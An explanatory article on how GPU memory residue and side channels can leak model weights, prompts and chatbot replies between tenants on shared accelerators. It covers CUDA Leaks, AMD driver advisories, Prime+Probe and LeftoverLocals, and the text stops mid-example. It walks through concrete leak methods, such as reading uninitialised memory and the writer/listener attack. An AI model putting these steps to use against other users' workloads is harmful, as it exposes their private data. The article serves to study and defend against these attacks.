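# GPU memory residue and side channels: how model data can leak on shared accelerators

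## How GPUs are shared and what model data passes through them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same operation on many pieces of data at once. GPUs were first designed to draw images, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and most large AI models now run on them. GPUs are expensive, and a single program often leaves much of the chip idle, so cloud providers and companies let several customers use the same chip, the same server or the same running copy of a model. A customer who shares hardware with others is called a *tenant*.

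Sharing a GPU can expose one tenant's data to another. The data may remain in memory that another tenant uses a moment later, and one tenant's work may measurably slow down another's. Researchers have used these effects to recover information ranging from the name of a neural network to the text of a chatbot's reply. How much an attacker can learn depends on where a model's data is stored on the chip and which parts of the chip the tenants share.

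### One request on its way through the chip

Before a language model can answer requests, the service's operator copies the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, into the GPU's *global memory*, the large main memory next to the processor. In the tests of *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026), the weights take up roughly 16 of the 24 gigabytes on an NVIDIA L4, a small card, and leave at most 8 for data the GPU must store about current requests.

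The server's ordinary processor, the CPU, receives the question and cuts the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a number and copies the numbers to the GPU's global memory. Then it starts a series of *GPU kernels*, functions that run on the GPU across many threads, often millions. One layer of the model may use one kernel or several.

A GPU has tens or hundreds of computing units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Each has its own *registers*, which hold the values that a thread is working on, and a small, fast on-chip memory that the program manages itself. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls this "shared memory", but the OpenCL programming standard's term, *local memory*, is less confusing because the memory belongs to one multiprocessor, not to the whole chip. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) gives its size as 16 to 64 kilobytes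 per unit on typical GPUs, and about 5 megabytes in total on a large AMD card with 84 units. Between local and global memory are caches, which the hardware automatically fills with recently used data. The largest, the L2 cache, serves all multiprocessors and holds 40 megabytes on NVIDIA's A100, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher*.

A layer's weight matrix is far too big for local memory, so a kernel processes it in rectangular pieces called *tiles*. A group of threads loads one tile of the weights into local memory, along with the matching tile of the *activations*, the intermediate values produced by the previous layer. The threads load individual values into registers, multiply them, add the products and write the result back to global memory, where the next kernel can read it. When a kernel ends, its multiprocessors are free for other work, but the data it left in local memory and registers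 stays there until it is overwritten.

The model processes all tokens of the question in one pass, the *prefill*. For every token it also computes keys and values, lists of numbers used to process later tokens, and keeps them in global memory as the *KV cache*. The last layer then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one as the first token of the reply. The rest are generated one at a time in the *decode* phase. Measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) confirm that each decode step fetches the weights from global memory again and reads the request's whole KV cache. An attacker who saw everything that passes through local memory during a single step could therefore, in principle, see nearly the whole model. The volume of data is a serious obstacle, however, and Sorensen and Khlaaf judged the weights of the output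 layer alone too large to steal completely.

The KV cache is large too. *PipeMax* (2026) gives its size as about 133 gigabytes for 512 simultaneous requests of 1,024 tokens each on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, or about a quarter of a megabyte per token. With long texts, the cache can become larger than the model's weights, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It holds keys and values computed from the text, not the text itself. Someone who has the same model can therefore test a guessed sentence by computing its keys and values and comparing them with those in the cache.

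| Kind of data | Where it sits on the GPU |
|---|---|
| Weights | Complete in global memory for as long as the service runs; tile by tile in caches, local memory and registers |
| Architecture (number, type and size of layers) | In no single place; it shows in the order, duration and memory use of the kernels |
| Activations | In global memory between kernels, in local memory and registers during them |
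| Prompt | As token numbers in global memory, and as keys and values in the KV cache |
| Reply | As for the prompt, and also in the last layer's activations and scores |

Unlike the other model data, the architecture can be learned without reading any of the victim's data, which is why so many published attacks target it.

### Ways of sharing, from loose to strict

Most people who use a language model over the internet share one *serving process*. They send text to the provider's software and run no programs of their own on the GPU. To keep the GPU busy, the software combines the decode steps of many requests into one batch, which it rebuilds at every step. The users share the model weights, the process and the pool of memory that holds the KV cache, so only the software's bookkeeping keeps their data separate. It usually does this with a block table, which records where each request's keys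 and values are stored. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) treats this table as the basis of modern cache management. Keys and values may also be kept after a request ends. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that the software can reuse what it computed for earlier turns of a conversation. Some services do the same across users whose requests begin with the same text (*prefix caching*).

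*Time slicing* lets tenants run their own programs one at a time, with the GPU's scheduler switching between them. NVIDIA GPUs do this by default. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues worked out the length of a slice by timing an empty loop, first alone and then beside another program. Loops of up to about 2 milliseconds took equally long in both settings. Slightly longer loops took about 2 milliseconds extra beside the other program, because it ran for a slice in between. The NVIDIA chips they tested can therefore switch programs before a kernel finishes, so Sorensen and Khlaaf's remark that GPU platforms generally finish one kernel before starting the next is wrong as a general rule for those chips. The difference matters less than it seems, since most kernels are short enough to finish within one slice.

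Under time slicing, a waiting tenant's data stay in global memory while another tenant computes. The tenants share the L2 cache and take turns using the same multiprocessors, including their local memory and registers. NVIDIA's documents are confusing about how well this separates tenants. *Concepts*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to partitioning GPUs, says that each program's context on the GPU has its own address space, so a program has no valid address for another's data. But NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (Kubernetes is software that distributes programs over a group of servers) warns of "no memory or fault-isolation" between programs that share a GPU this way. The warning most likely means that one program can use up the memory or crash another, not necessarily that it can directly read the other's data.

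NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) lets kernels from several client programs run at the same time instead of taking turns. A server process holds the connection to the GPU for all the clients, which keep separate address spaces but share memory bandwidth, caches, memory capacity and scheduling hardware. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, kernels from different clients may run on the same multiprocessor, and a fatal fault in one client terminates every client on that GPU. NVIDIA designed the service for programs that cooperate, and by default it admits only programs of a single user. It also has a multi-user mode, which NVIDIA describes as "dropping isolation between users". A program that runs at the same time as its victim can measure more than one that has to wait its turn, so in this respect MPS isolates programs less well than time slicing.

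A *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) is a GPU that the operator has divided in hardware into at most seven instances. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes, the smallest instance gets an eighth of the memory and about a seventh of the multiprocessors. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each instance has its own L2 cache banks, its own memory controllers and its own paths between them, so one tenant's heavy memory use should not slow another tenant. Researchers have tested these claims. Even as specified, the instances share the chip's power supply, cooling and connection to the host. An operator can also subdivide an instance into compute instances, which share memory and copy engines.

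A *virtualized GPU* appears to each virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) as a GPU of its own, with a fixed portion of memory that stays reserved until the operator destroys the virtual device. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its product lists several arrangements under this name. In one, the virtual machines take turns on the whole chip, so everything said above about shared caches and multiprocessors applies. In another, each virtual machine runs on a MIG instance. On two recent models, several virtual machines can take turns within one instance. The term doesn't specify the arrangement, so customers have to ask which one they are renting.

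Stricter arrangements give each tenant *whole GPUs*. Every GPU has its own global memory and caches, so tenants on different GPUs in the same server do not ordinarily compete for these. They still share the host's CPUs and memory, and the links that connect the GPUs to the host and to each other. A program on one GPU can also sometimes reach another GPU's cache. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack called Spy in the GPU-box, which used competition for cache space across GPUs to infer information about a model on a remote GPU. A tenant with a *whole server* has no neighbour inside the machine, but still shares the network and the provider's management software with other customers, and uses a server that others have used before and will use afterwards.

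### Reading data and inferring it

When programs use a GPU in succession, one program's data can leak to the next through *residue*, data that remain readable in memory after the program that wrote them has finished or lost its turn. An attacker's program requests memory and reads its contents before writing anything. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya et al., 2018) reported that the GPU hardware and drivers of the time did not erase memory, and that data persisted in global memory, local memory and registers after programs had released them. The remedy is *clearing*, which overwrites the memory, usually with zeros, before the next program can read it. Residue is the more alarming kind of leak because it exposes the victim's actual numbers. However, the survey notes that an attacker who takes over after a switch gets only the final snapshot of the previous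 program's data, not anything that program overwrote earlier.

A *side channel* is a measurable effect of a computation, such as its duration or power use, from which an attacker infers something about the underlying data or structure without obtaining the victim's data directly. Mohammadi and colleagues classify the known attacks on neural networks by the source of the leak (caches, memory traffic, timing, power, electromagnetic emissions or switches between programs) and by the attacker's target (the architecture, weights or inputs). They also distinguish remote attacks, which need only software, from physical ones. Some attacks that expose weights are physical. BarraCUDA, one of the attacks they review, recovered weights of a network's convolutional layers from an NVIDIA GPU through its electromagnetic emissions, which attackers measure with a probe that must be close to the hardware and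 that a cloud tenant does not have.

A *covert channel* uses the same kinds of effect on purpose. One program sends ones and zeros by keeping the cache busy or leaving it alone, and a second program, which should be isolated from the first, reads them by measuring the difference. Such an experiment proves that an effect crosses the boundary between the programs. But a covert channel of a million bits per second does not mean that anyone can steal a model at that rate, because the sending program already has the data and deliberately signals it as clearly as it can, which a victim would not do.

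Many side channels rely on *contention*, the slowdown that occurs when two programs use the same resource. Suppose an attacker's program repeatedly reads a fixed amount of global memory, and each round takes 1.0 milliseconds on an otherwise idle chip. If some rounds take 1.4 milliseconds, another program was probably using the memory at the time. Layers with bigger weight matrices produce longer slow stretches, so the sequence of stretches gives a rough outline of the model. Kim and colleagues, however, measured only how long the scheduler kept their own program waiting, which did not require contention for any particular resource.

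*Prime+Probe* is a more precise way to use contention in caches. A cache consists of many small sets, and each memory address can go into only one of them. Suppose a set has room for four entries and, when full, always discards the entry unused for longest to make room for a new one.

1. The attacker reads four addresses of its own that belong to this set, A1 to A4. The set is now full of the attacker's entries. This is the "prime" step.
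2. The attacker waits while the victim works. If the victim reads an address V that belongs to the same set, V needs a place, and the cache discards A1.
3. The attacker reads its four addresses again in reverse order and times each read. This is the "probe" step. A4, A3 and A2 come back fast, since they are still in the cache. A1 comes back slowly, because it has to come from global memory.

One slow read means that the victim used one address in this set. Two slow reads mean two addresses, and four fast reads mean that the victim did not touch the set. The last, slow read also pushes V out again, so the set is ready for the next round. The attacker never learns what was stored at V, only which sets the victim used and when. An attacker who repeats this over thousands of sets sees the timing pattern of a model's layers. On a real GPU, the attacker must first discover which addresses share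 a set. Manufacturers publish little about this, and Mittal and colleagues observe that most of what outsiders know comes from reverse engineering. Other programs on the chip also displace entries, and the attacker cannot tell which program displaced them.

### The attacker that most studies assume

In most of this research, the attacker is an ordinary tenant who can run GPU programs on the same hardware as the victim but has no administrator rights and no help from the victim. These conditions are easy to meet, because anyone who rents part of a GPU can run programs on it, and the standard programming interfaces typically need no special privileges. Some earlier attacks needed more, such as access to the GPU's performance counters, which operators can restrict. In a serving process, the attacker may need only to send requests and time the answers.

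The assumption that attacker and victim share the same hardware is harder to meet in the cloud than in an experiment. Experimenters put both on one GPU themselves, whereas a cloud customer requests a type of machine and the provider decides where it runs. Suppose a victim occupies 8 of a provider's 10,000 shareable GPUs and the provider places customers at random. Each rental then has a 0.08 percent chance of landing beside the victim, so the attacker needs 1,250 attempts on average. The attacker must also recognise when an attempt has succeeded, without being told who else is using the GPU. Mittal and colleagues list these layers of obscurity among the reasons that attacks on cloud GPUs are hard. Limited memory also makes sharing less likely, since an operator who wants to serve many requests will fill the L4's remaining 8 gigabytes with KV cache, leaving little room for another customer's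 work.

None of this protects against an attacker who will accept any neighbour's data, because that attacker doesn't need to find a particular victim. On a phone or an office workstation, the attacker's program is already on the victim's machine.

### What a success rate means

Side-channel studies usually report how often the attacker guessed right. *Accuracy* is the share of correct guesses, and it means something only next to the rate that blind guessing would reach. With 20 equally frequent options, chance is 5 percent. The *F1 score* combines two questions about each option. Precision asks how many of the guesses "it is model X" were right, and recall asks how many of the actual runs of model X the attacker caught:

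F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier predicts model X 60 times and is right 45 times, its precision is 0.75. If there were 50 runs of model X in all, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 score is about 0.82. Researchers then average the scores over all the candidate models.

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 20 well-known image-recognition networks a victim was training. Its average F1 score was 94.40 percent. With other programs running in the background, the average fell to 73.74 percent, and in the worst case, when the number of those programs varied widely, to 50.16 percent. Even the worst score is ten times what guessing would give, so the leak is real, but a score from a quiet laboratory machine is best read as an upper limit. The same method picked the right website out of 200 in 92.84 percent of cases. This is arguably the stronger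 result despite the lower percentage, because guessing would be right only half a percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues call their experiment on the networks "model recovery", a common but misleading term in this literature. The experiment was *closed-set identification*, in which the attacker recorded the timing pattern of each of the 20 candidate networks beforehand and then matched the victim's pattern to one of them. Such a classifier will name one of the 20 even when the victim runs a network that is not on the list. A correct match reveals only the network's name, which carries a little over 4 bits of information, while the weights in the L4 example amount to about 128 billion bits. If a company trains a standard network on private medical records, this attack reveals which standard network it uses but not the trained weights. If the victim runs an unmodified public model, the name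 does lead to the weights, but anyone could already download them.

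## Data left in main memory and registers, from CUDA Leaks to AMD's 2026 advisories

In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested whether residue passes between programs by writing recognisable numbers from one program and looking for them from another. They used two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for scientific computing and a consumer GeForce GT 640. Their attacking program used standard functions of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose GPU programs, and needed no administrator rights. It recovered data from global and local memory and, on one of the cards, through registers.

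### Reading back another program's global memory

The test on global memory had four steps.

1. The victim program reserves four blocks of 64 kilobytes. It fills two of them with a known series of numbers and runs a kernel that copies these into the other two.
2. The victim exits, and the driver takes the memory back.
3. The attacker's program reserves four blocks of 64 kilobytes, writes nothing into them and runs the same copying kernel.
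4. The attacker transfers the last two blocks to the host's memory and finds exactly the victim's numbers.

The attacker recovered all of the victim's data only by reserving exactly as much memory as the victim had released. Other amounts gave partial recovery. Di Pietro and colleagues could not check the reason because NVIDIA's driver was closed-source, but it is probably that a driver tends to assign the same addresses when it receives the same requests in the same order. The attacker's blocks then exactly overlap the victim's old ones. With four blocks of 32 kilobytes, the attacker would cover at most half of the victim's 256 kilobytes. Blocks larger than the victim's may not fit into the freed space, in which case the driver places them elsewhere.

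An attacker can get around this by reserving all the GPU memory available at that moment and searching it. Di Pietro and colleagues tested this method in a second experiment against SSLShader, a published program that encrypts web traffic on a GPU. They made SSLShader repeatedly encrypt the same 4 kilobytes of text, the opening of the *Divine Comedy*, with a fixed key. The attacking program made 100 attempts per round, in 50 rounds on each card. On average, 30 percent of attempts on the GT 640 and 12 percent on the Tesla found either the whole text or part of the key.

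The attacker knew in advance what to look for, so these rates measure how often the data were recoverable, not how often an attacker without that knowledge would have recognised them. Di Pietro and colleagues argue that such an attacker could at least narrow down the search for keys, because keys look more random than most other data in memory.

When a program encrypts data on a GPU, the final state exposed to an attacker may contain only the encrypted text, which is often not secret. SSLShader leaked more because it stored the original text separately and never overwrote it. A language model's weights aren't overwritten either, so the final state of a serving program would include the complete model, while most activations would be gone. However, another program can't receive that memory until the service stops, so residue in global memory threatens weights mainly when a job ends, crashes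 or moves to another machine.

### Local memory and spilled registers

Local memory, by contrast, leaked while the victim's process was still alive. The victim ran a kernel 50 times, filling the local memory of every multiprocessor each time, and the attacker's kernel read that memory between runs. The attacker recovered all the values in their original order, which was surprising because the Tesla's local memory is spread over 14 multiprocessors. CUDA Leaks recorded where each group of threads ran and found that the GPU assigned multiprocessors in the same sequence every time, so each of the attacker's groups ran where the victim's corresponding group had just run.

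NVIDIA's software set local memory to zero when the victim's process exited, which stopped the leak. That would not protect a model server, whose process may run for weeks. Sorensen and Khlaaf later rebuilt a chatbot's replies from data left in local memory on other manufacturers' chips.

The third leak exposed global memory through registers. If a kernel declares more registers than the chip has, the compiler places the excess in global memory, which is called *spilling*. The attacker's kernel declared thousands of registers, wrote nothing into them and copied out their contents. On the GT 640, some of this spill space overlapped with memory that another program still owned, so the attacker could read that program's data while it was in use. This data was not strictly residue, and clearing memory after use would not have protected it. Di Pietro and colleagues considered this the most dangerous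 of the three leaks and attributed it to a probable driver bug that only NVIDIA could fix. They could not reproduce it on the Tesla.

The attacker obtained little data. It reached 32,000 different locations in the victim's memory after 1,000 rounds and 320,000 after 10,000 rounds, spaced 32 bytes apart. If each location held one 4-byte value, the total was about 1.3 megabytes, one eighth of the area the locations spanned. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 16 gigabytes of weights on the L4 card described earlier. A shorter test had already yielded 32 to 256 kilobytes after two rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the longer series. The attacker also tried to write to the locations it could read while the victim computed checksums. All the checksums were correct, so the flaw apparently allowed only reading.

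Di Pietro and colleagues then measured how long clearing would take. Overwriting local memory at the end of a kernel took 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GT 640, regardless of how much memory the kernel had used. They judged this acceptable, and it is a short delay for a kernel that runs for seconds. But a language model starts many short kernels for every token, and the delay would be added to each. For global memory, the time rose in proportion to the amount cleared, which ranged from 16 to 512 megabytes. They wanted the driver or the hardware to do the clearing, because programmers write for speed and often use kernels that others wrote.

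### Turning leftover bytes into readable data

An attacker who reads residue gets unlabeled bytes. Earlier researchers had therefore compared statistics of those bytes with a list of profiled web pages, so they could identify only pages on the list (closed-set identification). Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) recovered the images themselves in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*.

The attacker's program first fills the GPU's memory with a single byte value, so that anything different must have come from a program that ran later. It then repeatedly checks how much memory is free. When the amount rises, another program has just released memory, and the attacker's program reads it. It discards the 4-kilobyte pieces that contain only the fill value or only zeros, then joins the remaining pieces that are next to each other in memory.

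Next, the attacker has to find the images. Each pixel takes up four bytes, one of which gives its transparency and is nearly always at its minimum or maximum, so image data stand out. A frequency analysis then gives an image's width, which isn't recorded in the memory, because neighbouring rows resemble each other and the byte sequence nearly repeats once per row.

Zhou and colleagues used this method to recover data left behind by the Chrome browser, Adobe Reader, the image editor GIMP and the mathematics program Matlab. From Chrome they got fragments of the address bar, tabs and page content, including readable website addresses, an account name and email titles. From Adobe Reader they got pieces of a PDF's text.

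They report that the attack also worked on virtualized platforms. When a customer shuts down a virtual machine that had a whole GPU to itself, the host computer stays on and the card keeps its power, so the old data remain on the card when the next customer's machine starts, unless the provider clears it first.

None of the four programs was a neural network. The trick for finding the width probably would not work on a trained weight matrix, because its rows don't resemble each other as the rows of a photograph do. But an attacker who knows the model's architecture already knows the size of every matrix and would not need the trick.

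### Clearing on release and clearing on allocation

AMD disclosed a flaw of the same kind in its Linux drivers in February 2025. According to AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, the drivers did not clear global memory sufficiently, so a malicious program could read values that another program on the same GPU had left there. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2024-36353, and AMD rates its severity at 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine but no action by the victim.

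Linux kernel 6.10 contains the fix. AMD followed with updated drivers for its Radeon graphics cards in May 2025 and named a fixed kernel for embedded processors in July. The company does not believe that the flaw affects products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, and lists its Instinct data-centre accelerators as unaffected. CVE-2024-36353 is mostly a problem for people who run models on a desktop, laptop or workstation. Sorensen was among the researchers who reported it.

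AMD does not explain in the bulletin why ROCm was unaffected, but the history of its driver suggests a reason. Graphics programs generally get GPU memory from the driver through a route called GEM, and ROCm programs use another called KFD. Until 2019, the driver cleared KFD memory *on allocation*, overwriting it just before giving it to a program. Felix Kuehling of AMD then changed the driver to clear it *on release*, when a program gives it back. His reasons were that memory released by a KFD program could be reused in other ways without being cleared, and that programs had to wait while the driver cleared the memory they had requested. A companion change, which openSUSE includes in its version of Linux, made the driver overwrite the memory in the background and hold it back until the overwriting was finished.

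Clearing memory on release protects the data of the program that gives it back, no matter which program receives the memory next, but it doesn't remove data from memory that another part of the system released without clearing. Clearing on allocation removes whatever data was there before, but only when a program obtains memory by a route that clears it. A driver with several routes can therefore leave old data in memory it hands out, even if each route clears on either release or allocation.

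AMD's driver had such a gap from 2019 to 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-46229 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the KFD route set the option for clearing on release but not the one for clearing on allocation. The sequence was probably this:

1. The driver uses a piece of GPU memory for a *page table*, the list that translates a program's memory addresses into physical locations.
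2. The driver frees this memory without overwriting it.
3. A ROCm program requests memory, receives the same piece and finds remains of the page table in it.

The leftover data made programs crash because AMD's library for exchanging data between GPUs requires certain fields in new memory to be zero, and its connections failed when they were not. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026), a copy of the official entry, lists kernel 5.4, which introduced Kuehling's change, as the first affected version. vuln.today lists 6.6.140, 6.12.90, 6.18.32 and 7.0.9 as the first fixed versions in their respective kernel series. The severity score of 5.5 is based only on the crashes and includes no loss of confidentiality.

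That seems too lenient, since a program could read data that wasn't its own. Still, the flaw is weak evidence that models are at risk. The driver continued to clear memory released by ROCm programs, so a customer's weights should have been erased before anyone else received that memory. The official description mentions only leftover page table data.

AMD's engineers had discussed the missing option two years earlier. On 26 March 2024, Deucher (2024), in *[PATCH 1/2] drm/amdgpu*, proposed setting it for the KFD route. He conceded that programs would wait longer for memory but thought the change "aligns better with user expectations". Kuehling (2024) replied within hours that it would cause "unacceptable performance regressions for ROCm applications" unless another set of changes came first. Those changes let the driver track which free memory was already zero, so it would not have to clear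 that memory again.

Later that year, Deucher added clearing on allocation for the GEM route in *drm/amdgpu*, which also stopped the bursts of high processor load that clearing on release had caused. In the discussion of Deucher's *[PATCH] drm/amdgpu* (2024), the developer Marek Olšák said that clearing memory with the chip's copy engine can take up to 33 times as long as with its compute units.

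Tracking which memory is clean introduced a new risk. Users reported games that froze or displayed incorrectly, and developers traced the problem to memory that the driver had recorded as zero but that contained a different value. The bug report, *drm_buddy clear page tracking sometimes returns non-zeroed pages*, describes a uniform fill value, not another program's data. But the same mistake could expose another program's data if a wrong record led the driver to skip clearing.

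GPU drivers have sometimes cleared memory for reasons other than secrecy. In *drm/amdgpu*, Kuehling made the driver for GPUs with extra error detection overwrite all memory when it was released, because markers of damaged data could otherwise pass from one program to the next.

### Registers that nobody cleared

Data can also leak from registers without first spilling into global memory. The hardware assigns each thread some of its multiprocessor's registers and reassigns them to another thread when the first finishes. Normal programs write a value into a register before reading it, but an attacker can write a kernel that reads first. If the hardware has not cleared the registers, the kernel gets the last values of an earlier thread, which may have belonged to another program.

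Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin described this attack in the paper *Whispering Pixels*. AMD responded in August 2024 with *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, confirming the flaw as CVE-2024-21969 and rating its severity as medium. According to AMD, a malicious *shader*, a small program that typically computes the colours of an image, could read pixel data left in the registers.

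A language model's kernels would leave behind weights, activations and partial sums by the same mechanism that leaves pixels. *CUDA Leaks* reports that the GT 640 gives a group of threads up to 65,536 registers of 4 bytes each, or 256 kilobytes, compared with 16 kilobytes of local memory. But new values continually replace old ones, and an attacker has to work out which thread each leftover value belonged to, so recovering a short-lived result is more plausible than collecting a whole model.

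AMD's remedy is an operating mode, off by default, that clears registers between programs and prevents programs from running at the same time. It prevents this because registers can pass between two programs running at once without a switch to trigger the clearing. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, with a host driver for the MI300X, a data-centre accelerator. Updates for some embedded processors did not arrive until January 2026.

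In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another flaw involving registers, CVE-2026-0427. The GPU's firmware did not properly clean up "shared register resources", so an attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could gain access to resources shared with another. The flaw, which AMD's own staff found, affects three data-centre accelerators, the Instinct MI210, MI300X and MI325X, and one server graphics card, the Radeon PRO V710. The fix for the accelerators is version 8.2.0.K of GIM, AMD's driver for hosts that divide a GPU among virtual machines. That version dates from June 2025, so operators who keep their drivers up to date had the fix eleven months before the disclosure. Owners of the V710 have to request the fix from AMD.

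The severity score is only 4.6 out of 10, partly because the attacker must be an administrator. That requirement offers little protection in a cloud, where customers usually administer the virtual machines they rent. However, AMD rates the possible harm to confidentiality as low, and the description doesn't specify which registers it means. They could be control registers, which store a device's settings and contain no model data. AMD also mentions possible damage to integrity and availability, which would fit control registers at least as well as leftover activations.

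The same bulletin lists a more serious vulnerability, CVE-2024-36323, with a score of 8.8. A malicious virtual machine or program might use the registers of the JPEG decoding circuits on several MI300 series accelerators to read and change a victim's data. AMD dates the fix to December 2024.

An advisory of this kind establishes that a security boundary had a flaw, without showing that anyone used it to extract a model. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-0427 in its assessment of 15 May 2026, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces. AMD has not published an experiment that recovers weights, prompts or replies through this flaw.

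### Prompts in the host's memory

Clearing the GPU perfectly would still leave copies of a prompt in the host computer's memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) looked for such copies in software for running language models locally. They put a random identifier into each prompt, waited for the reply and searched the serving process's memory for the identifier. They assumed the attacker was another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension or a plugin. This threat is realistic on a personal computer, but a separate cloud customer would not have that access.

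In one test, the GPU did part of the work for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. After one request, the researchers found nine markers in host memory. After two more requests, they found all sixteen planted by then, including those from the first request. In a separate measurement, nine markers remained after the server had been idle for ten seconds. After the server process ended, they found none in its former memory regions, though the physical memory may have kept the data longer. They tested only one model in this way, and did not test a model that runs entirely on the GPU.

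The GPU makes little difference here because the copies come from work that the CPU does before the model starts. The CPU unpacks the request, inserts the text into a template, and splits it into tokens, and each step can create a new copy. When text outgrows the space reserved for it, the program copies it to a larger space and leaves the old characters behind. The memory allocator then keeps the old space for later use without erasing it.

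Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to remove the residue. They sent requests from twelve users, one after another, to a server without GPU support, then found 110 copies of text from eleven of them. They next changed the server to overwrite the KV cache and some of the structures that hold prompts. The number of copies fell to 78 and the volume of recovered text fell by 69 percent, but the remaining copies still exposed the prompts of eleven of the twelve users. Overwriting the KV cache changed the response time by less than 0.6 percent.

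## LeftoverLocals: rebuilding a chatbot's replies from on-chip memory

In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security company Trail of Bits, disclosed that GPUs from several manufacturers left one program's data in local memory, where the next program could read it. They named the flaw LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). They tested phones, laptops and graphics cards from many manufacturers, and used the leak to rebuild the replies of a language model that another user was running. *CUDA Leaks* had reported the same kind of leak on NVIDIA cards ten years earlier.

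### The writer and the listener

The test uses two programs. The *writer* repeatedly runs a kernel that fills the local memory of every compute unit, or multiprocessor, with the number 123. The *listener* repeatedly runs a kernel that reserves as much local memory as the GPU allows and, without writing to it first, copies its contents to global memory. The CPU then searches the copy for 123. If the listener reliably finds the number, the GPU is vulnerable.

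The two programs can belong to different users of a server or run in separate containers, which are meant to isolate programs that share an operating system. On a phone, they are two apps, and the tester switches back and forth between them. A kernel that reads memory before writing to it breaks the rules of GPU programming, but the affected platforms neither prevent nor log such reads, so a victim has little chance of noticing the attack.

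Sorensen and Khlaaf put the number of tested devices at 11, from seven manufacturers, but the lists in the paper version by Sorensen and Khlaaf name 14. Eight of them leaked:

- an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and a MacBook Air from Apple
- two graphics cards and a processor with built-in graphics from AMD
- two phones with Qualcomm chips

On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener found nonzero numbers but never the writer's 123. Arm reviewed the results and concluded that the numbers had not come from another program. An NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070, a small Intel computer and a Motorola phone with an Imagination GPU returned only zeros.

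Some Imagination GPUs were still vulnerable. Two days before the disclosure, Google told Trail of Bits that it had observed the leak on other Imagination devices. Imagination Technologies (2023) maintains a list of driver flaws, and an entry from January 2024 lists all releases of its driver kit up to 23.2 as affected.

Finding no leak on one device is therefore weak evidence about the manufacturer's other products. The evidence that NVIDIA's devices are unaffected is a test of one graphics card and the company's own statement. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research on leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs had already made the company aware of the problem. Intel never replied to them.

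### Identifying the model from fragments of its weights

In the demonstration, the victim chatted with WizardLM-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT GPU. The model ran in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The attacker ran a listener on the same GPU.

The card has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so the listener can copy at most 84 × 65,536 = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 megabytes, in one run. Sorensen and Khlaaf treat the model as 33 layers with one matrix multiplication each, and 33 × 5.5 gives their figure of about 181 megabytes per query.

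This is an upper limit for one pass through the model, reached only if the listener runs after every layer and finds every compute unit full of the victim's data. A reply of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes.

Since local memory holds tiles of both weights and activations, roughly half of the leftover data are weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimate 2.5 megabytes of weights per layer, or about 80 megabytes for the whole pass. The victim used a compressed model that stores each of its 7 billion weights in about 5 bits, for a total of about 4.4 gigabytes, so 80 megabytes would be just under 2 percent of the model. The real share is probably smaller, because software often unpacks compressed weights into 4-byte numbers before multiplying them. In that case, 80 megabytes would hold 20 million weights, or 0.3 percent of the model.

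Even a fragment this small is enough to identify a public model. The attacker can download the popular open models and search them for the leaked weights. Separately trained models will practically never share a sequence of even a few dozen weights, so a match would be conclusive. Sorensen and Khlaaf don't report trying this on a collection of models, but they assumed it would be straightforward, which seems reasonable.

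If the model is secret, the attacker has nothing to compare the fragment with and is left with a fraction of a percent of the weights. At 20 million weights per pass, covering the whole model would take at least 350 passes, even if each one exposed a new part. The passes would probably overlap, because local memory holds only the tiles that each compute unit loaded last, and a kernel that divides its work the same way every time will tend to leave the same tiles behind. The attacker would also have to work out where in the model each tile belongs.

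Sorensen and Khlaaf write that the leaked data are not enough to reconstruct the whole computation, and that the attack requires an open model that the attacker can obtain. The first stage identifies the victim's model from a set of known candidates, and the attacker gets the full weights from a public download, not from the victim's GPU.

The risk is harder to judge when a company has privately trained an open model further on its own data. The leaked fragments might still resemble the public original closely enough to identify it, and an attacker might then be able to use the original's weights to reconstruct some of the replies. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not test this.

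### Recomputing the reply one token at a time

The second stage targets the output layer. This layer scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying a list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix with one row per token.

Suppose the list contains only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the vocabulary has three words:

| Word | Row of the matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
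| dog | 0, 3 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
| tree | −1, 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 |

"Dog" has the highest score. An attacker who knows the matrix and reads the numbers 2 and 1 from local memory can do the same calculation and get the same word.

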